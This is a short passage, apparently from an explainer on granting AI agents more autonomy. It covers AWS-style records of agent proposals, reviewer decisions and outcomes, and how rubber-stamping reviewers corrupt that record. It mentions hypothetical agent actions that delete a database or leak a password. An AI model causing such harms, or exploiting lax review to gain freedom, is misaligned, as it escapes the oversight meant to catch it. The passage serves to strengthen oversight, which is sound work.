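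AWS recommends a similar progression, in which an organisation records what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what happened, then gives the agent more freedom if the record is good. The organisation can take that freedom away if the agent starts to do badly.

Rubber-stamping also produces a good record. If a reviewer approves 97% of requests without reading them, the agent and the reviewer will seem to agree almost always. Recording what happened afterwards can reveal that an approved action deleted a database, but not that it leaked a password nobody has used yet. An organisation that relies on this record could give an agent more freedom because the reviewers had stopped checking. To avoid this, it should count only decisions by reviewers who have recently caught planted cases, or have a second reviewer judge a random sample of the agent's actions without seeing the first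 decision.
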